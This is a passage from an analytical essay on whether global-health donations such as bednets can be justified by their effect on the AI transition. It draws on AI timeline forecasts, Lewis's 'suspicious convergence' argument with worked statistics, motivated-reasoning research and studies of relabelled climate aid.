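- On a "supervaluational" rule, it is indeterminate whether buying the nets is permissible.

She finds the last of these the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. Under the other two, both options have the same status, so the donor might as well pick one at random. None of the three rules settles which option the donor should choose.

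The size of the possible effect matters a lot, though. Suppose the same donor thinks $1 million of nets can't change the risk by more than one in 10 million, which is 820 lives. With the same range of 45% to 55%, the AI effect lies between −82 and +82 lives, so the project is worth between 118 and 282 lives and looks good at every probability in the range. Someone who thinks nets have little effect on AI can therefore keep buying them. The problem arises only for those who think the effect is large, which means those who accept the weight premise.

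Another reply is that this kind of uncertainty is everywhere. Greaves points out that governments face it when they raise taxes or go to war, and individuals face it when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, yet most people cope. The commenter on Mogensen likewise notes that similar arguments would apply to decisions about one's own self-interest. This is a good reason to keep making decisions despite the uncertainty, but it doesn't support basing them on the AI effect. People choosing a job usually rely on what they can predict about it, such as the pay and the work, and the equivalent for a donor is the direct benefit.

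*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Her treatment of the old lady relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. A book drawn from an unknown shelf has a one-in-two chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a one-in-ten chance if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, since we rely on one for coin tosses and medical trials, although she admits that nobody knows quite how to state it. If she is wrong, we are also clueless about the effects of helping old ladies, and presumably about those of alignment research, but that still gives us no reason to value nets by their effect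 on AI.

### Effects that come too late

A project's effect on the AI transition also has to come before the transition is settled, which now looks like a serious constraint for slow projects.

In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the investigators found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

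The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

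The transition continues after both milestones. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a long time to transform the physical world. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when a capability arrives from the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The second date matters more here and is harder to forecast.

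Take a ten-year programme to strengthen a health ministry, which starts in January 2027 and spends the same amount each year. Assume that each year's spending adds equally to its AI effect, either at once or after a lead time of two years. The share of the effect that comes too late is then:

| Transition settled by | Too late, with no lead time | Too late, with a two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
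| End of 2027 | 90% | 100% |
| End of 2029 | 70% | 90% |
| End of 2034 | 20% | 40% |
| End of 2038 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the transition is settled by the end of 2027, a 25% chance that it takes until the end of 2029, and a 25% chance that it takes until the end of 2034. The 50% figure is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and using it here assumes that the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI settles everything, which is harsh. With a two-year lead time, only 17.5% of the programme's effect arrives in time, and six-sevenths of that comes from the 2034 scenario. People who fund slow projects for their effect on AI are therefore mostly relying on a slow transition, even though the argument is urgent because the transition might be fast.

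The forecasts may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings cover the automation of AI research, not whether AI that excels at research will quickly become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli also doubts the reported speed-ups. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI researchers' answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

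METR's own measurements are also mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. METR scores a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's work with those of the tasks AI completes inside companies at an 80% success rate, and finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long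 for Google.

However, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. The sceptics may well be right about 2027, but even if the transition is settled only at the end of 2029, 90% of the ministry programme's AI effect would come too late.

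Forecast dates also change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the three forecasters' timelines had barely changed, but by November they had shortened sharply again. A ten-year project will outlast dozens of such updates, so designing one around the latest would be unwise. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, advises equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come in 2027 and plans that fail if they come later.

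Governments or companies might also slow AI down on purpose. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel put the chance of a delay of a year or more at about one in five. Oscar estimates that accounting for possible delays makes work that pays off on medium timelines perhaps twice as valuable. The result is similar in the example, where moving 25 percentage points of probability from the 2027 scenario to the 2034 one raises the share of the ministry programme's effect that arrives in time from 17.5% to 32.5%.

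Lead time and uncertain direction each reduce the expected effect, and the reductions multiply. Suppose the ministry programme saves 200 lives per $1 million, like the nets, and that its AI effect is 52% likely to help and 48% likely to do equal harm. If only 17.5% of that effect arrives in time, its full size would have to be about 3.5 in a million per $1 million to equal the direct benefit, which is three and a half times the effect assumed above for money spent on AI directly.

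## Why the best work for one goal is rarely the best for another

Donors chose bednets because nets save children's lives cheaply. If the nets' effect on AI matters more than that, it would be quite a coincidence if nets were still the right thing to buy. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) gave the name "suspicious convergence" to claims that what someone already favoured for one reason is also best for a quite different one.

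In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver tells her that the opera is best for that too. He might be right. But one thing is rarely best for two different purposes, and Oliver likes opera, so Eleanor has reason to suspect that he chose the opera first and looked for reasons afterwards.

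Lewis shows how surprising Oliver's claim is by picturing every option as a dot on a chart, with one axis for each goal's score. If the scores are unrelated, there is no convergence, and the best option for the arts is no more likely than any other to be best for welfare. With strong convergence, the dots lie on a straight line, and the same option is best for both goals. Lewis thinks most pairs of goals show weak convergence, where the dots form an ellipse, so a high score on one goal makes a high score on the other more likely but far from certain. He includes the causes that effective altruists care about, and says that what is good for global poverty is generally good for the far future too, at least broadly.

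When convergence is weak, trade-offs are one reason the best work for one goal differs from the best for another. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Similarly, a charity may minimize its cost per bed net by skipping the slow work with health ministries that might have made a government more capable.

The other reason is chance, which makes the best work for one goal unlikely to be the best for another even if there are no trade-offs. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2015) imagines that wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation is a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average). They will probably be fairly ordinary in conscientiousness, because exceptional conscientiousness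 is too rare to expect in a group of ten. But there are perhaps 500 people at three standard deviations, and about eleven of them will be at least two above average in conscientiousness. Those eleven are richer than a typical member of the top ten, so the richest person is probably very intelligent but not one of the most intelligent.

### A hundred projects and two scores

Suppose we score 100 projects for direct benefit and for AI effect. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect straight line. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the lookup table that Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, provides. The best project for AI therefore has an expected AI score of about 2.5. For the project with the greatest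 direct benefit, the expected AI score is

0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 1.25

A donor who picks the project with the greatest direct benefit gets, on average, half the available advantage in AI effect. That average score of 1.25 is still good, since only ten or eleven projects in 100 would normally beat it. But the actual score varies a lot, and about one time in twelve the chosen project is below average in AI effect.

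(Lewis gives nearly the same example, in which someone four standard deviations up on one measure is on average two up on the other. He attaches it to an R-square of 0.5, meaning that one measure accounts for half the variance in the other. It actually belongs to a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for only a quarter. With an R-square of 0.5 the second figure would be 2.8.)

The chance that one project comes first on both scores is about 11%. In Gwern's simulations, the correlation would have to be about 0.91 to raise that chance to 50%. The chance also falls as the number of projects grows. With two projects and a correlation of 0.5, the same one comes first on both scores two times in three. With a million projects, this is very unlikely even at a correlation of 0.95.

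The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it is probably too high for malaria and AI. If the true correlation is 0.1, the project with the greatest direct benefit has an expected AI score of only 0.25. If whatever makes a health programme cheap also makes it worse for the AI transition, that project's expected AI score is below average.

Bell curves also understate the loss, because the best projects are often many times better than ordinary ones. Suppose that all AI effects are positive, and that each extra standard deviation in a project's underlying AI score multiplies its effect by two, three or ten. The table gives average AI effects as multiples of the median project's, with the correlation between the underlying scores still at 0.5.

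| Each standard deviation multiplies the effect by | Best project for AI | Project with the greatest direct benefit | Share of the best effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 48% |
| 3 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 36% |
| 10 | about 610 | about 150 | 25% |

The averages in the bottom row make choosing by direct benefit look better than it usually turns out, because a few very lucky choices account for much of the 150. The median for a donor who chooses this way is about 18, compared with about 290 for the best AI project.

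Lewis says a double winner is less surprising when there are few options, when the correlation is tight, or when the distributions have heavy tails, meaning a few enormous values. In the table, heavier tails leave the chance of a double winner at 11%, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the projects. Choosing the wrong project just loses more value.

When scores are heavy-tailed, the same option can come top on two measures if its extreme scores have a shared cause. If 100,000 of the world's eight billion people are elite in something, and the fields are independent, about one person should be elite in two. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, a Substack essay, counts around fifty, though the comparison is rough because the fields were chosen after seeing who had succeeded. The essay attributes the overlap to success in one field leading to success in another.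 For example, Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles got him into films, and film fame helped make him governor of California. Someone who thinks the best malaria programme is also the best thing for AI needs to show a similar connection, and the enormous variation in charities' effectiveness doesn't establish one.

### Coal, gas and chicken

Commenters on Richard Chappell's *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (2024), a forum post about how a large funder divides its money, disagreed about whether Lewis's argument holds in real cases. One thought people put far too much weight on Lewis's speculative essay, given how many examples there are of work that helps with two problems at once. One of the best climate charities also seems to be among the best for air pollution, deworming seems to help education, and cultivated meat could do a lot for the climate.

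Another commenter replied that these benefits are shared but the best option still differs. He said that moving from coal to gas is a 15-fold improvement for air pollution but only a twofold one for greenhouse gas emissions. He thought the best project for air pollution might be taking the sulphur out of diesel, which does little for the climate.

He gave both figures in passing, without a source. The twofold figure fits the usual rule that a gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant, though methane leaks reduce the gain. The 15-fold figure is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the coal plant filters its smoke and how many people live downwind.

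The two numbers also overstate the difference in results. Cutting the harm from air pollution 15-fold removes 93% of it, and halving the harm to the climate removes 50%, so the switch does less than twice as well on air pollution as on climate. If the true figure for air pollution were ninefold, the switch would still remove 89% of it.

That is enough to change which project is best, though. Suppose wind power removes both harms entirely but costs one and a half times as much as gas. For the price of replacing one coal plant with gas, a donor could replace two-thirds of a plant with wind. Gas would then remove more of the plant's air pollution harm (93% against 67%), while wind would remove more of its climate harm (67% against 50%).

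The commenter's other example was meat substitutes. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering would probably work on replacing chicken, and someone who wants to reduce emissions would clearly work on replacing beef. Both would be working on alternative proteins, so an outsider could easily mistake their projects for the same one.

In a comment on Lewis's essay, one reader connected it with the Tinbergen rule in economics, which says that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many policy instruments. The commenter had applied the rule to foreign aid in a report on climate policy, which argued that it might be better to fund a gas plant to reduce poverty, and pay separately for rainforest conservation, than to look for one project that does both. But one comparison in the report points the other way. Paying Ugandan farmers to preserve their forest, which is meant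 to help with both problems, prevented emissions at $0.46 a tonne in a trial, while the average cost of preventing deforestation in Brazil was $13 a tonne. The combined project was 28 times cheaper even without counting any benefit to the farmers. One trial may not scale, and farmers who own forest may not be the poorest people in Uganda, but the example shows why we should check the numbers before ruling out that one project is best for both goals.

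A donor who wants the largest total doesn't need two separate projects either. In the example with 100 projects, the one with the highest sum of both scores will score about 2.17 on each, or 4.34 in total. The winner on direct benefit scores 2.51 on that and 1.25 on the other, or 3.76 in total. So someone who thinks both benefits matter should choose by the total. About two times in three, that project will also top at least one of the separate lists, though it will rarely top both.

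### The recursive test

Lewis noticed a second, related coincidence. Some advocates of animal charities came to believe that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and argued that animal charities were still best because they would spread concern for other species. If that is now the main reason to fund them, the advocates should look for the animal charities that spread such concern most effectively, which are unlikely to be the ones that spare the most hens per dollar. Yet the charities they recommended for the sake of the far future were usually the ones they had already recommended for sparing hens.

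This test applies the argument about causes again within a single cause, and it works for AI too. Suppose we fund health programmes mainly because they leave governments freer to make peaceful agreements, as Hinchcliffe suggests. Then it matters a great deal which governments those are. A donor might look for countries with some influence over chips or AI treaties, and might care more about the health of working-age officials than of two-year-olds. A donor who fears that healthier countries will produce more people who can build advanced chips would also avoid some places where nets are cheap and effective. The resulting list should look rather different from GiveWell's. If it is the same, the AI effect probably isn't influencing the donor's choices, even if the donor gives it as a reason.

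The donor does have one good answer, which is that the AI effect may come from exactly what the programme already maximises. If every case of malaria prevented gives a health ministry the same small amount of relief, and relief is equally useful everywhere, then the cheapest way to prevent cases is also the best malaria programme for the AI transition. The two scores would be almost perfectly correlated within malaria work, and an unchanged list would be no surprise. But the donor has to argue for this, and it isn't very plausible that relief matters equally for every ministry. The donor would also still need a reason to work on malaria instead of tuberculosis or road safety, which burden ministries too.

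A commenter on Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* applied a version of the test to whole causes, and thought it would be pretty surprising if the top causes on short timelines were very similar to those on long ones. The commenter worried that people would ask whether AI makes their current work useless instead of whether they could do much more good elsewhere. The team accepted that rebutting the extreme claim that other causes are useless carried this risk.

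Some people change their list of recommended work when the goal changes. When MacAskill took the AI transition as the goal, he proposed work on the character of AI systems and on AI persuasion, which nobody would have chosen as a way to reduce malaria or help hens. His list may still be wrong, but at least it depends on the reason he gives for it.

Failing the test doesn't prove a donor wrong, either. Lewis says that Oliver could be biased and correct, and that Eleanor should usually keep talking to him because he may know things about opera that she doesn't. Lewis also accepts that some people have good reasons to keep their current projects, such as personal fit or doubts about the new argument, and admits that he made the same suspicious arguments for work on global poverty. The statistics can't settle whether people who keep their old projects are rationalising, because that is a question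 about psychology and institutions.

### Shared problems and powerful tools

The most thorough reply to Lewis is *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a forum post from December 2021. It offers ten admittedly weak arguments that the best work for the far future and the best work for people now might be the same, and claims only that this would not be surprising. Its author calls the case "a bit contrived" and suspects that someone could write an equally long list for the opposite view. One commenter thought this admission was by far the most important part and should have come first.

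One argument is that both groups face the same problems. The post takes Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe this century, one in six, and spreads it evenly over the century to get about one in 600 a year. That is about 32 times the average person's annual chance of dying of malaria. The post also claims that this is more than ten times the risk from every other major cause of death, which can't be right, since heart disease kills roughly one person in 900 each year. A commenter pointed out that Ord's figure includes events that some people would survive, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

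Even with those corrections, the argument is strong. Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to worry about pandemics and AI. But the argument supports moving from malaria to AI. People who want to keep buying bed nets need a reason to think that nets are also good for the AI transition, and it doesn't give one. One critic also doubted that anyone can reduce catastrophic risks cheaply enough to compete with nets when only present lives count.

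A second argument is that some tools may be so powerful that they are best for nearly everything. The post's examples are becoming prime minister, fixing science and promoting economic growth. It notes that the economist Tyler Cowen recommends growth for the sake of the long-term future, while another writer recommends it for global development. The same power could make a tool the best option for both goals, so this argument is a better reply to Lewis than an appeal to heavy tails alone.

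A powerful tool may do harm instead of good. One critic of the post expected growth to speed up AI capabilities more than AI safety. Another started from odds of close to 50–50 that growth and scientific progress reduce existential risk, because people cause almost all of that risk. If the odds are even and the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the expected effect is zero, however powerful the tool is.

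The same critic raised this problem about work to improve how institutions make decisions. Better forecasting helps an institution pursue its existing goals, and some institutions have goals that are bad for the future. The post's author, who had worked on British policy, replied that their projects targeted particular functions of government, such as risk management, and that a well-run government seems pretty positive. The critic was also more optimistic about such targeted work. This partly supports the reply, but the recursive test applies again, because once someone chooses which institutions and functions to improve for the sake of AI, the project is no longer the general one that was supposed to be best for everything.

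The post also argues that people who try to do good usually fail unless they get quick feedback on their results, so the best work for any goal may come from the small set of things we can measure. Lewis agrees that convergence is less surprising when there are few options. But counting how many children sleep under nets doesn't show whether the nets helped an AI treaty. A rule strict enough to exclude speculative AI projects also excludes the speculative AI effects of bednets, which leaves helping children as the donor's reason to buy them.

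### When a rough proxy is the best guide

The commenter who had called Lewis's essay overweighted raised a more serious challenge. They agreed that the best option for one goal is very unlikely to be the best for another. But they argued that when all the work aimed directly at the second goal is speculative, a project with well-proven benefits for the first may be a better bet.

Lewis concedes in a note that if we can't estimate something well directly, we may do better with a proxy, a different measure that tends to go along with it. The better guide is whichever correlates more strongly with the truth. Suppose that, for the 100 projects, our direct estimates of AI effects correlate with the true effects at only 0.2. If we choose the project with the highest estimate, its true score will average 0.2 × 2.51, or 0.5. If direct benefit correlates with the true effects at 0.5, choosing by direct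 benefit gives 1.25. Combining the two in the best way gives about 1.3, assuming that the errors in our estimates are unrelated to direct benefit.

The reply is statistically sound. It also explains how a donor could fail the recursive test honestly, because someone with no usable information about AI effects has no basis for changing the list. But it depends entirely on the correlation of 0.5 between direct benefit and AI effects. If the correlation is 0.1, the poor direct estimates are the better guide. The commenter expected a positive correlation because healthier and richer countries should be more stable, generosity tends to spread, and people who get quick feedback do better work. These are reasons to expect some correlation, but they don't show how large it is.

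Even if we can affect the AI transition best by working on something else as a proxy, that proxy could be diplomacy training, electoral reform or primary schools. Hinchcliffe compares two proxies, animal campaigns and global health, which were already among effective altruism's favourite causes. It would be odd if the best proxy happened to be on such a short list. Lewis says that advocates rarely compare their proxy with its competitors, and that comparison is what the proxy argument most needs.

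### Claiming less

Much of the suspicion disappears if the donor makes a weaker claim. Lewis illustrates this with veganism. It's hard to believe that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but much easier to believe that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and somewhat worse on taste.

"Bednets help the AI transition a bit" is a far weaker claim than "bednets are among the best things to buy for the AI transition". With a correlation of 0.5, the project with the greatest direct benefit has about an 11% chance of being the best for the AI transition but a 92% chance of being above average. (An above-average project may still not help if the average project does nothing for the transition or makes it worse.) Lewis's argument does not count against the weaker claim, but that claim also justifies much less. A donor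 who makes it may add a small AI effect to the direct benefit, but has no grounds for preferring bednets to direct AI work or for saying that AI is the reason to buy them.

If we list the ten best of our 100 projects for direct benefit and the ten best for AI, the lists will share about three projects if the correlation is 0.5, and only about seven if it is 0.9. A commenter on Lewis's essay argued that even if the two winners differ, the set of great options for one goal will be almost the same as the set for the other. These figures show that this is too optimistic for weakly related goals. Lewis replied that if one small class of options keeps coming top on different measures, we should still ask why.

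Three in ten is still far more than none, so some readers of Lewis are wrong to assume that work chosen for present people can't be good for the future. Gwern warns against inferring that one quality doesn't matter to another because different people top the two lists. Height helps a great deal in basketball, even though the tallest player isn't the best. If direct benefits and AI effects were unrelated, two lists of ten from the same 100 projects would still share at least one entry two times in three. A funder whose health list and AI list never overlap should check whether anyone has scored the health projects for their AI effects.

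## Telling relabelled work from redirected work

Suppose a malaria charity starts saying that its nets help the AI transition. It may have redirected its work, for instance by sending nets to districts where relief for the health ministry matters most. Or it may have relabelled the work, changing the description but still sending the nets to the same places. Even then, the staff may believe the new description, because people are good at convincing themselves that there are good reasons for what they already want to do.

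### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a particular conclusion affects how someone gathers and weighs evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the experiments and distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, but they don't notice that the wish influences which memories and rules for weighing evidence come to mind.

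In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious.

The bias has limits. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Both camps found more fault with the methods of the study they disagreed with. But after reading a single study, and before the experimenters gave them any criticisms of it, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. Kunda infers that people accept unwelcome evidence when they can't refute it.

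Vague questions leave more room for bias. People rate themselves above average more often on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear ones, and they do so less often when an experimenter gives them a specific definition of the trait. Whether work "helps the AI transition" is at least as vague a question as whether someone is sensitive.

The largest body of evidence comes from American politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment asked people to judge information that differed only in whether it suited their politics. In one, Democrats and Republicans read identical welfare policies and preferred whichever their own party supposedly backed. The average correlation between suiting someone's politics and getting a better rating was a moderate 0.245, with almost no difference between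 liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of welcome information is higher than a randomly chosen rating of unwelcome information about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Baron and Jost objected that these experiments might be measuring sensible updating. Someone with good reasons to think the death penalty deters murder should be a little suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Ditto's team defended its interpretation in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), but had already conceded in the original paper that such explanations are hard to rule out completely. The objection also applies to charities, since someone who has spent ten years in malaria control may have good reason to expect it to do good in many ways. The comparison with men makes the caffeine experiment harder to explain this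 way. None of these experiments studied charities, so they make bias among charity staff likely but don't measure its size.

### When the label is worth money

Funders who care about AI give organisations a reason to describe their work as AI work. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for global health proposals, for example, offered grants of up to $10 million. A charity that wants such a grant can change its work, which means giving something up, or change how it describes that work.

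Suppose a charity would have to give up $400,000 worth of existing activities to change its work, and would lose $2 million in future grants if it were caught relabelling. Relabelling is then cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Few people would do this calculation deliberately, but they don't need to, because motivated reasoning can lead staff who need the grant to believe the new description.

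*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010) describes the same incentive in foreign aid. A government can impress voters who worry about the climate by funding more climate projects, but it must then cut something else. Relabelling existing projects as climate projects requires no cuts, and hardly anyone checks the labels.

### What researchers found when they recoded climate aid

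Since 1998, rich countries have labelled their aid projects by whether climate change is the main aim, a secondary aim or not an aim. The labels go into a public database at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, along with short project descriptions, so researchers can read the descriptions and judge each project's aim for themselves.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa searched almost 637,000 projects from 1995 to 2008, 10,414 of which donors had labelled as climate-related. They judged 41% of the labelled projects clearly relevant and 31% clearly irrelevant, and could not judge the other 28% because the descriptions gave too little detail. The labelled projects included a Belgian festival of love films and an American study of the sounds elephants make.

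Politics explained some of the mislabelling, but not most of it. Each extra percentage point of Green members in a parliament went with a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share of projects labelled as climate aid, whatever the projects contained. That is a sizeable effect, given that donors labelled only 1.6% of all projects. Still, the models accounted for at most about 15% of the variation, and carelessness and confusion over the rules also played a part. *Are international climate aid really climate-related?* (Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet, 2023) later examined 63,195 labelled projects and found that 48.6% had nothing to do with climate, but that the electoral motive held only for the less wealthy donors.

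Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had labelled for 2012 as helping countries adapt to climate change. They found that 66% did not explicitly aim at adaptation, and another 8% gave too little information to judge. They could confirm only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had claimed as adaptation aid. Over half of the mislabelled projects seem to have had some other environmental purpose, so many officials had probably confused adaptation with a neighbouring field. A charity would make the equivalent mistake if it used a language model to plan its bed net deliveries and called this work on the AI transition.

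Most of the problems were with the weaker label. Where donors had called adaptation a secondary aim, the researchers agreed in only about one in nine cases. *Beyond creative accounting* (2026), a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, finds that projects with the same label account for most of the growth in climate aid. Between 2009 and 2023, spending on projects with climate as a secondary aim rose tenfold. Spending with climate as the main aim nearly tripled, but so did spending with no climate aim. This is a problem for anyone who values health work partly for its effect on AI, because "it also helps a bit with AI" is the easiest claim to defend against Lewis and probably also the easiest to abuse.

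### What outsiders miss

These percentages probably overstate the relabelling. Weikmans and colleagues admit that officials may have known more about a project than its public description contained, but add that some of the people applying labels had no more information than the researchers did.

In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) trained a language model on the judgements of Weikmans and colleagues, then compared its results with those of experts who had reviewed detailed documents for 117 projects. The experts judged that donors had overstated the climate aim in 22% of the projects, while the model flagged 54%. The experts can therefore have agreed with the model on at most about two in five of the projects it flagged. Across 46,280 projects from five large donors, correcting for this difference cut the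 estimated rate of overstatement from 75% to 32%, with a plausible range of 20% to 48%. The range is wide because the correction depends on so few expert reviews, but even a rate of 20% would mean that many projects were wrongly labelled.

A new label can also correct an earlier omission. UNCTAD notes that donors labelled 58% of their renewable energy funding as climate aid in 2009 and 85% in 2023. Solar farms were just as relevant to the climate in 2009, but officials had probably been leaving the label off because it meant more paperwork. Likewise, a pandemic-preparedness group that first mentions AI in 2026 may have noticed a real connection to its work that no one had previously paid it to look for.

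### How far the comparison holds

The climate studies are good evidence that labels become unreliable when people are rewarded for using them and nobody checks them. But the percentages don't apply to AI, for several reasons.

Climate labels have written rules, which require a project's own documents to state the climate aim. The OECD issued a new handbook for them in May 2026, *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance*. There is no agreed rule for "helps the AI transition". Anyone recoding AI grants would have to write one, and a critic who thinks nets have no effect on AI would write a very different rule from Hinchcliffe's.

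The labels record aims, while Hinchcliffe's argument is about effects. A bed net can affect the AI transition even if nobody meant it to, so recoding could show that a charity never had AI in mind, but not that its work has no effect on the transition. If a charity says only "our existing work probably helps a little", it has not claimed to have changed anything, so finding that its work stayed the same doesn't count against its claim.

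Rich countries had also promised that their climate money would be "new and additional". In *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'* (Gabbatiss, 2024), Ian Mitchell of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that a donor who uses existing aid money is either relabelling old projects or diverting money from areas like health, and both break the promise. But someone who believes that effects on the AI transition matter most should want donors to divert money towards work that improves it, and should object only to relabelling.

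Total spending doesn't show whether work was redirected or relabelled. Mitchell's team calculated that about $27 billion of the $94.2 billion in public climate finance for 2022 came from existing aid, because total aid had grown by only $67.2 billion since 2009. The result would be the same whether donors closed clinics to build solar farms or relabelled the clinics as climate projects.

### Signs to look for

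To tell redirected from relabelled work, we have to look at what an organisation did:

- Did its budget lines, staff, sites or partners change? By Lewis's recursive test, a malaria charity that now works for the sake of AI should probably have changed some of them.
- Did the AI rationale come before the decision? If it first appears in an application to an AI funder two years after the programme began, it can't be why the programme began, although it might be a reason to continue.
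- Did the organisation drop anything because of it? This is the most telling sign, because relabelling is attractive precisely when it lets people avoid giving anything up. But an organisation with new money can add projects without cutting any.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call does fairly well on these questions. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) set out the reasoning in June, before the funder had chosen any grantees. The funder particularly wanted new organisations and people new to the area. One of the call's examples, a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs in poorer countries, would make little sense without AI. The call also excludes projects that simply use AI in clinics, schools or farming, which blocks one of the easiest kinds of relabelling.

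The call doesn't list anything the funder stopped doing to make room for it, so it looks like an addition to the health portfolio rather than a redirection. Its claim is also more modest than Hinchcliffe's, since the funder still judges these grants by their effect on health and incomes. The published plan is therefore good evidence that the funder isn't relabelling old work, but applicants still could be. Mousa says investments in clinical trial sites, drug regulators and health data in poorer countries might matter more in a world transformed by AI, but people in global health wanted money for all of these long before 2026. Comparing such an applicant's proposal with the organisation's plans from before the call would help show whether the work has been relabelled.

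A funder could make that comparison more reliable by giving it to someone with no stake in the answer. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* cites officials who said that some countries have climate labels checked by statisticians or consultants outside the ministries, who are not responsible for meeting the politicians' targets. A funder could also tell programme staff before a review begins that they will have to defend the AI rationale, since telling them at the end is probably too late. Kunda cites experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less bias, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

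### A biased person can be right

A charity that fails all these tests may still be right about the effect of its nets, as Oliver may be right about the opera. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, which Lewis warns against in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. Lewis adds, though, that bias is a good reason to discount someone's testimony. An advocate who gives only sound arguments may still mislead by leaving out those on the other side. This is a serious problem when judging effects on the AI transition, because we depend heavily on advocates to tell us which considerations matter.

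People inside a field may also agree with each other because they know more. Lewis suggests ways to tell knowledge from bias. Insiders who know more should be better at predicting related matters, such as where expert opinion will move next. We could also compare people who heard the AI argument before they joined a health charity with those who heard it afterwards. If only the second group thinks health work is excellent for the AI transition, the order in which they learned things probably explains their view.

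The same questions apply to AI specialists. If everything depends on AI, their field is the most important in the world, their expertise is worth more, and donors should send them money that now buys bed nets. Expertise doesn't protect them from bias. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* cites research finding that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Lewis gave examples of suspicious reasoning about animals, poverty and life extension, but couldn't think of good ones among people working on the far future. He listed his own bias as a possible reason.

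That some people have left global health to work on AI doesn't settle much either. They may have followed the better argument, but in recent years they would also have had a financial reason to move. We learn more from people who gave up a well-paid AI job because they decided other work mattered more, or who moved into AI before it had much funding.

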